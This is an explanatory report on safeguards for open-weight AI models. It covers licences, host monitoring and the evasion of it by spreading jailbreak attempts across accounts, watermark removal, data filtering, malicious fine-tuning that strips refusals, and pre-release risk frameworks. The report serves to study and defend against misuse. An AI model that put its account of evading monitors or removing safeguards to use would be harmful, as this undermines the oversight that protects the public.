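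Even permissive licences carry a few conditions, mainly that anyone who passes the work on must include the licence text and credit its creator. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence they claimed. Where a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it preserved its copyright notice. These omissions create legal trouble for honest users more than danger. But they show that licence documents often get lost when a model is passed on, and a licence's ban on dangerous uses depends on those same documents.

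Many developers set no such ban. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had a use policy that the model's page or licence mentioned. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their pages nor their licences refer to it.

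A use policy can also contradict the model's licence. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample, gives everyone broad rights to use and modify the work, and Chae and colleagues argue that a separate document therefore cannot take some of those rights away. They add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. A developer could avoid these problems by writing the restrictions into the licence itself, as Meta does for Llama. It would still lack a practical way to detect violations, which Chae and colleagues list as one difference between open-weight and closed developers.

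### What a host can see

When a classifier labels a request as prohibited, the operator's system can block it, pass it to a weaker model or flag the customer's account. If the operator keeps a record, it can later compare the request with others and have a person read the flagged exchanges. It can then ask the customer for identification, restrict the account or close it.

The record matters because some attacks are invisible in a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation works with probability *s*, independently of the others, then:

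chance that at least one of N attempts works = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would be lower because variations of one prompt tend to fail together, but repeated attempts still help. A classifier that judges each request separately may flag few of them, but anyone who reads the log will notice 500 versions of the same question. Anthropic says that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests.

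Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept no record of their requests. For Mythos-class models, a category that includes Fable, Anthropic overrode those agreements from 9 June 2026 and began to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Its employees may read a conversation only if the system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or must keep it by law.

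The company soon relaxed its data retention policy. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on the customer's own cloud and Anthropic analyses some data where there is "substantial evidence" of misuse. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Commercial considerations therefore partly determine how much a host sees, and customers with confidential data have reason to push for less.

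### What a host misses

An attacker can spread requests over many accounts. In the example above, 50 accounts would need to send only ten variations each, and ten similar questions look much like a user struggling to phrase something. The operator can still catch this by comparing requests across accounts, but any account with a no-retention agreement leaves a gap in the records. Identity checks make the method harder, because the attacker then needs 50 people or 50 convincing documents. They help less against someone who divides a project among several companies' models, since no single operator sees the whole project.

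Hosts also see text but rarely see what people do with it. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software reads the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or break in. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that providers of closed models have only a narrow view of how people use the results. When a company builds its own product on an API, the operator of the model may know that company well but know nothing about its customers.

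These limits are serious, but the operator of a hosted service can at least monitor its use. Nobody else notices when a person tries 500 variations of a request on a private copy, and that person could skip the attempts altogether by fine-tuning away the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that once weights are public, the developer cannot observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Investigators may later find evidence on a seized computer or in a victim's records, but they have no operator's account history to search.

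People who use an open-weight model through an inference host are again visible, at least to that host, if it chooses to look.

### Watermarks

A developer that cannot monitor a model's users might still hope to recognise the model's output by a watermark, a hidden signal. In one common method for text, software adds the watermark as it chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. The software uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured, with a different half at each step, and leans slightly towards the favoured tokens. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A 200-token text without a watermark contains about 100 of them, give or take seven, so a text of that length with 140 almost certainly carries the watermark.

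A host can watermark every answer it sends out, but a private holder chooses their own generation software and can leave the watermark out. Researchers have therefore trained watermarks into the weights themselves, so that the output carries them whatever software runs the model. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks of generated content can become undetectable after quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. People often make these changes for ordinary reasons, so a watermark that compression destroys would be missing from many of the model files in use, even if nobody had tried to remove it.

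Even a durable watermark would identify only the model that wrote a text, not the person who used it. If investigators found a popular open-weight model's watermark in a fraudulent email, a very large number of people could have had the copy that generated it. If the model were hosted, its operator could search its logs for the account that received the text.

A developer could learn more from watermarks after a gated release than after a public one. Some methods identify a single copy of a model, so a developer could give each approved recipient a slightly different file and, if one leaked, work out who had received it. This would give recipients a reason to be careful, but it would not undo the leak, and a recipient who expected a watermark could try to modify the file before passing it on. The method cannot work for a public release in which everyone downloads the same file.

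### Tracing derivatives and borrowing evidence

Other methods trace where a model came from. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so researchers can identify a derivative by its resemblance to the original model. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that work out from the weights alone which models were derived from which. A developer could use these methods to show that a company had built a product on the developer's model and ignored the licence.

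Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a platform the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and new models arrive every day. The methods also have trouble with models merged from several parents, and with distillation, which copies no weights. Most have not been tested against someone who deliberately disguises a model's origin. Many also need the weights of both models, which an investigator does not have if the derivative is on a private drive.

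Developers and researchers can also track what people publish, as 10a Labs did with models that users had stripped of their safety training. This can give early warning that someone has removed the safeguards from a new release. It cannot show how people use the modified model, and it misses anyone who modifies a model and keeps it private.

Tse and colleagues suggest looking at comparable hosted models for evidence of how people use open-weight ones. If an operator finds that criminals use its service to write extortion demands, the developer of an open-weight model with similar abilities can assume that some people use its model for the same thing. The developer can then test for that use before its next release, or warn likely victims. But criminals who expect monitoring have the strongest reason to run a private copy, so evidence from hosted services probably underrepresents the most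 careful attackers. It also does not show how often the misuse happens on private machines.

Tse and colleagues conclude that such indirect methods can reveal some kinds of misuse but do not close the gap in visibility. Few developers report using even the existing methods. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 models and found no mention of watermarks, fingerprints or any other means of tracing the models.

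### Confidential work on a private copy

The lack of outside monitoring is also one of the main reasons to hold the weights. A security team investigating a break-in may have files that contain passwords, customers' details and a list of unrepaired flaws. To use Mythos, the team has to pass verification, accept monitoring and trust how Anthropic handles its data. If it runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines, the files stay there, and no classifier interrupts the work for resembling an attack. Tse and colleagues list this kind of defensive use among the benefits of open weights.

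An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 gets the same privacy as a legitimate user, and the developer cannot deny it to the attacker alone because it cannot tell the two apart once both have the weights. Monitoring on the customer's own cloud, as Anthropic now offers, comes closer to both protecting privacy and detecting misuse, because most of the data can stay with the customer while software checks for misuse. But Anthropic can require this monitoring only because it can refuse to supply the model, and someone who already has a model's weights can decline to be monitored.

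Regulators can monitor how some institutions use open-weight models. A hospital's regulator, for example, can require it to log how its staff use the model and can inspect the logs, without the developer having to see patient records. This oversight depends on institutions keeping honest records, and it covers only those the regulator already knows about, so it misses a person who runs the same model at home without telling anyone.

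## Safeguards that stay in the file

A developer cannot watch how people use its model on their own computers, so its influence over that use depends mostly on what it did to the file before release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or remove part of the model. Some of these measures hold up much better than others once somebody alters the file.

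### Filters and refusals

The filters on a hosted service run on the operator's computers, so someone who downloads the weights does not get the filters. Developers can publish filters alongside a model, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off.

A copy of a model's weights includes its learned tendency to refuse some requests. Anyone who holds the copy can usually remove that tendency with a modest amount of further training, and the model keeps most of its knowledge and skill.

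Holders can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own notes could make it less cautious without realising it. If the clinic fine-tuned through a company's API instead, the company's filters would still screen the requests and answers.

A model that refuses a question may still contain the answer, so researchers have looked for ways to prevent the model from ever learning it.

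### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they first removed documents on topics that could be relevant to biological weapons.

The filter had to search hundreds of millions of documents without using much computing power. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 papers on the unwanted topics, and a simple program flagged documents containing at least two of them. About 92% of documents passed this stage without being flagged. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were actually about those topics. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

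The stricter version of the filter removed every document flagged by the word list, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, including many harmless ones. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on general knowledge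 and common sense did not fall noticeably.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, training them on specialised biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not teach them the material either.

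How much protection this gives depends on what an attacker lacks. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make even though they are fairly harmless, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

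### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Someone who holds a copy of such a model can therefore make up for some of what the filter removed by connecting it to a search engine or a folder of papers.

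This matters less when the information is easy to find, because the person could have read it without the model, and more when the model can combine many papers and apply them to a new problem.

The same weakness could be useful to a host. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train one model without the sensitive knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted users. The company could withdraw that access at any time. If the model's weights are open, anyone who obtains the database can connect it to their own copy.

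Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to be rude or comply with a bad request, whereas a laboratory technique appears in a few documents that a filter can find.

### A weaker result for gpt-oss

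OpenAI also filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models. It reused GPT-4o's filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two scored similarly on general tests, so the researchers expected the filtering to leave gpt-oss weaker in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

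The comparison is less direct than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two OpenAI models differ in more than their biology data. But there is also a simple reason why halving a dataset might achieve little. Suppose a fact appears in *k* documents and a filter removes each of them with probability *r*, independently of the others. Then:

chance that at least one document survives = 1 − rᵏ

If a fact appears in ten documents, a filter that has a 50% chance of removing each one leaves at least one in 99.9% of cases. A filter that catches 99% of such documents leaves at least one in about 10% of cases. A model may have to see a fact several times to learn it, so a filter that misses one document may still keep the model from learning the fact. But real filters tend to miss similar documents together, such as those in a language the filter's word list does not cover.

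The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* could catch nearly everything it targeted because its makers were willing to lose a lot of harmless biology text. A company that wants to sell its model to biologists will be more reluctant to remove that much. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how a developer does it. They add that developers often don't document how much data they removed, which makes the results hard to compare.

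Wallace and colleagues interpret the same finding more hopefully. If the missing biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. This is reassuring only to the extent that the released model's existing knowledge of biology is acceptable.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied data filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a different danger. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training. Its ability to find and exploit security flaws grew with that training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

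To measure the effect of these cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
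| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores for K3 and the DeepSeek model. Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

One likely reason is that hacking skill overlaps heavily with programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list this kind of overlap, and the one between attacking and defending computer systems, among the open questions about data filtering. Moonshot also started from a finished model, K3, rather than filtering from the start of training as O'Brien and colleagues did, so K3.1 Pro probably kept K3's existing knowledge of security.

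AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 that June, so the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability had been deliberately reduced, still matched the best closed model of about five months earlier.

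AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot did not promise a harmless model. By its own test, it met its aim because people could already use a stronger open model from DeepSeek. This standard concerns marginal risk, and it becomes easier to meet as other developers release stronger models. Even if each developer stays just behind the leader, the ability available to everyone still rises with every release.

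The cuts also affect defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws will probably also be worse at showing which ones are serious. Anthropic can give vetted security teams a less restricted version of its hosted model, whereas Moonshot had to choose one level of ability for everyone who downloads the file.

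### Training meant to resist alteration

Since filtering does little to change a model's behaviour, some researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving its processing of ordinary material unchanged. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal state during training to push it towards harmful answers, so that it learns to behave well anyway.

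The record of such methods is poor. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer, consistently undid existing techniques. In their own experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology. A safeguard that fails in this way would disappear from many derivatives whose makers did not want to remove it. The researchers left out another method, TAR, partly because others had found that it made models less fluent and still did not withstand fine-tuning well.

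A common explanation is that training applied to a finished model changes its responses more than the knowledge stored in its weights, so a little more training makes that knowledge accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent this by teaching their models false biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to replace than missing ones. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

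Circuit breaking was more useful when added to filtering. It made the filtered models much worse at answering questions using an abstract in the prompt, which is where filtering fails. But none of the models, including those with both protections, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make removing them expensive. A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove would stop many people who could afford to remove one for $10. However, this protects the public only until someone who has removed the safeguard publishes the altered file.

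### Parts that a developer can leave out

A developer who uses filtering must choose between a model that has a sensitive ability and one that lacks it, or pay to train both. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that provides both from a single training run. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, and two are at Anthropic.

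A language model consists of many layers. GRAM adds small extra modules to each layer, one for every sensitive subject, next to a large core that is always on:

layer output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the software turns on the virology module and always updates it, but only sometimes updates the core, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. When the model trains on general text, the software updates the core and occasionally turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

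A developer can then switch a module off for some users of a hosted service, or delete it before publishing the weights. Only deletion helps for a published file, because anyone with a copy could switch a dormant module back on.

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on a small model trained on children's stories, treating four topics as if they were sensitive. They scored each model by the share of normal training that would produce an equally good one. On topics they kept, GRAM scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. On one topic they removed, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Neither score is close to zero, presumably because much of what helps a model write about deadlines also helps it write other stories.

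They then trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and computer code plus four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. GRAM again did about as well as filtering at removing the targeted abilities and keeping the others. It did clearly better when only part of the sensitive data was labelled, which is closer to what a developer would face in practice. The team also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more of the removed ability, while the harm to other abilities stayed small. Producing five versions of a model this way cost a fifth as much as five separate training runs.

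These results are promising, but the models were small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, 560 times as many as the largest GRAM model. The researchers measured how well their models predicted text on each subject, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also tried to restore a removed ability with only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a more determined attacker would recover part of it.

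A similar approach might suit mixture-of-experts models, a design often used for very large models. In such a model, Kimi K3 for example, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into chosen experts and keeping it there during later training. The developer would remove those experts from the public file and keep the complete model for authorised users.

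In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said modular training might be a promising way to make them safer, and argued that testing before release should determine whether the risk can be reduced. If the method works at full scale, a developer could publish a useful model with some abilities left out and offer the complete version to security teams or virologists as a hosted service. The safeguard would then depend on the complete file not leaking and on nobody else publishing a model with the missing abilities.

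### Locked files on a user's device

All the measures so far assume that a holder can read and change the weights. A company that builds a model into a phone app can try to prevent this by encrypting the file, so that somebody who copies the app gets only scrambled data.

Ordinary encryption protects the file only while it is in storage. To run the model, the phone has to decrypt the weights, and a skilled owner may be able to copy them from memory or find the key in the app. A stronger design keeps the key in the phone's chip, which decrypts the weights inside a protected area that other software on the phone cannot read. The file is then useless on any other machine, and nobody can fine-tune away the model's refusals without first breaking the protection.

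App makers have often not taken even the simpler precautions. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 popular mobile apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of those that contained machine-learning models, 41% did not protect them at all. The researchers used fairly simple techniques to extract models from 66% of the protected apps they tested. If that rate held for all the protected apps, models could be extracted from about four in five of the apps that contained them. Those were mostly small models for narrow tasks, and a company with a more valuable model has more reason to use the protection in modern chips.

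Even so, the company has to protect the same weights on every phone it sells, because an attacker who breaks the protection on just one can upload an unlocked copy that runs anywhere.

A lock also doesn't stop the model from answering harmful requests. If the app works offline, the owner can try as many versions of a forbidden prompt as they like without anyone noticing. The company can reduce this problem by making the app report back or renew its key every month, but then the app needs a connection and customers lose some of the privacy that made a local model attractive.

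| | Hosted service | Locked file on a device | Open-weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the model | Users never receive the weights | Possible after breaking the lock | Anyone can do it |
| Fine-tuning | Only as the operator allows | Possible after breaking the lock | Anyone can do it |
| Monitoring | The operator can do it | Only if the app reports back | Only the holder can do it |
| Withdrawal | The operator can stop the service | Works if the app must renew its key | Existing copies keep working |

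Locked files fit poorly into a law that distinguishes only between files and services. The phone's owner stores the weights but cannot read them. The company has distributed millions of copies, most of which it may be able to disable, but it has not published the model in any useful sense. If somebody breaks the lock and shares the unlocked weights, the model becomes as hard to recall as any open-weight model, even though its developer never decided to release it.

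## Testing before release: one standard or two

OpenAI could replace a faulty version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the service itself. A developer that publishes weights cannot replace the copies other people hold, so it has to find serious problems before release.

A company that tests a hosted service can test the system its customers will use, with the filters, account checks and monitoring in place. The model may contain dangerous knowledge, but the service can still pass if users can't access it. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, train away the refusals and train the model in new skills. Whoever tests the weights before release therefore has to estimate what a capable person could do with them.

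OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on written questions about biological threats. The version it planned to release scored about zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then gave a copy further training, and it scored higher than their estimate for human experts. That first score would be useful to a company hosting the model, provided the company also checked whether users could get around the refusals. It shows very little about what a determined person with a copy of the weights could do.

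Hosted services that offer fine-tuning need part of the same testing. Tse and colleagues point out that customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can also override its refusals, although the operator can still withdraw the feature.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They were simulating a skilled team of attackers that could collect its own training data and spend over a million dollars on computing time, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

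OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release any of the altered weights.

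The main comparison was with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" level in its rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also tested three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. On most of OpenAI's tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly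 increase the biological capabilities available to the public but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The altered model stayed below o3, and all the models failed in five simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general problems, such as poor use of time or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

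These results estimate the worst case, but a real attacker might do better. The training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple tools, and people will keep inventing better ones as long as copies of the file exist.

The comparisons are biased in opposite directions. OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open-weight models than it was. But for biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 with jailbreaks. If real attackers could get less than that from o3, gpt-oss would add more to their abilities than the comparison suggests.

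The result of a worst-case test also depends on which attacker the testers imagine. A model that is safe with a lone amateur for a week may not be safe with a funded team for a year. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often don't state which attacker they assumed, so outsiders cannot compare their results. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

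### Why a download can fail where a service passes

Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, offer a more general framework. They consider four dimensions of risk:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model.
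- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release is too dangerous when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing the weights makes the environment harder to oversee and gives more people the chance to misuse or alter the model. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a downloadable model becomes too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. When measuring a downloadable model's capability, they would include whatever a well-resourced holder could get from it by fine-tuning.

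The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk remains acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as limiting access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted API while the developer considers making the weights downloadable. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. Identity checks and filters can make a yellow-zone model safe enough to host but not to publish, so a developer that wants to publish the weights mostly has to wait.

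Suppose a developer has a model that can attack small company networks. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement and give no formula, but a simple one with invented numbers shows how their argument works:

expected extra attacks = people who try × share not stopped × added chance of success

| | Hosted service | Download |
|---|---|---|
| People who try an attack each year (threat source) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
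| Share stopped by controls or by the cost of hardware (environment) | 95% | 40% |
| Added chance of success for each of the others (capability) | 2% | 3%, after fine-tuning |
| Expected extra attacks a year | 1 | 18 |
| Extra attacks a year that society can absorb (resilience) | 5 | 5 |

The service passes only because of its controls. Without them it would enable 20 extra attacks a year, so the model belongs in the yellow zone. The developer could offer it through an API and withhold the weights.

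The same numbers give the highest acceptable ability in each case. To stay within the limit of five attacks, the service could add at most a 10% chance of success for each attacker who gets through, while the download could add only about 0.8%. The limit on ability is therefore twelve times stricter for the download, even though the limit on harm is the same.

This difference depends on how well the operator controls its service. If filters and bans stopped only half of the attackers, the service's limit would fall from 10% to 1%, almost as low as the download's. The standard for an inference host that serves an open-weight model with few safeguards would then need to be only slightly more lenient than the standard for the download.

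The result can also change over time. If defenders used the period of hosted access to fix the flaws the model exploits best, the added chance of success from the download might fall to 0.5%. Publishing would then enable three extra attacks a year, which is within the limit.

Choosing the numbers is the hard part. Resilience is especially difficult to measure, and a developer eager to publish can assume that society will cope. Two developers could follow the framework conscientiously and still put the same model in different zones.

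### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

The example counts every attack that the model would enable, including attacks people could have carried out with another model. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues argued for counting only the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds. There is a good case for this, because if an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking a new one gives up its benefits and prevents very little harm. But as Zhang points out, people have to agree on what to compare the new model with, which is often difficult.

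In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get in an attack on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then, reached step 11, and the best closed US models averaged 28.5.

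K3 therefore got six steps further than any earlier downloadable model, but it did nothing that closed models could not already do. Neither comparison quite measures its marginal risk. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker cannot do. The most relevant comparison would be with what attackers can get from closed models with the safeguards on, which changes whenever somebody finds a jailbreak or an operator fixes one.

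K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows how quickly the reassuring cyber results for gpt-oss stopped applying to open-weight models in general. The network had no active defenders, however, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

Another weakness of judging each release by its marginal risk is that small increases add up. If each new model is 10% more capable than the best one already available for download, capability more than doubles after eight releases. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models also consider absolute risk, and Tse and colleagues want them to review the cumulative trend periodically.

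### How far open models lag behind

A developer can estimate marginal risk partly from the gap between open and closed models. In July 2026 AISI put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

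AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested models on fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. CAISI, which assessed GLM-5.2 separately, likewise found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

Later estimates for cyber are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, gives a slightly lower figure. It compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks on software with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced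 about five months earlier.

The gap in general ability appears to be smaller. Epoch AI found that the leading open models were an average of four months behind closed ones in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. Raschka compares open models only with publicly available closed ones, and companies may have stronger models in private.

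The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers of open models prepare more for the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, a regulator that relied on published scores could overestimate the abilities of both a new open model and the older open models it is compared with.

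Price also affects marginal risk. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and the DeepSeek model cost $0.28, although the real cost of running the DeepSeek model may differ. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, so two models with the same score can pose different risks.

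AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before everyone can download something similar. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Somebody still has to repair those vulnerabilities, and five months is not long for a hospital or power company with old software to make the repairs.

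The gap also gives a rough idea of what one release adds:

attacks added by a release = extra attacks per year × years until an equally capable open model would have appeared anyway

The hypothetical model would enable 18 extra attacks a year as a download. If a leading closed developer published it when open models were five months behind, the release would add five months' worth of attacks, or about 7.5. If another company were going to publish an equally capable model a month later, the release would add only 1.5. Either way, the attacks would continue at 18 a year once somebody had published such a model. Every developer can point to a rival that is about to publish, and some of those rivals may be waiting for someone else to go first.

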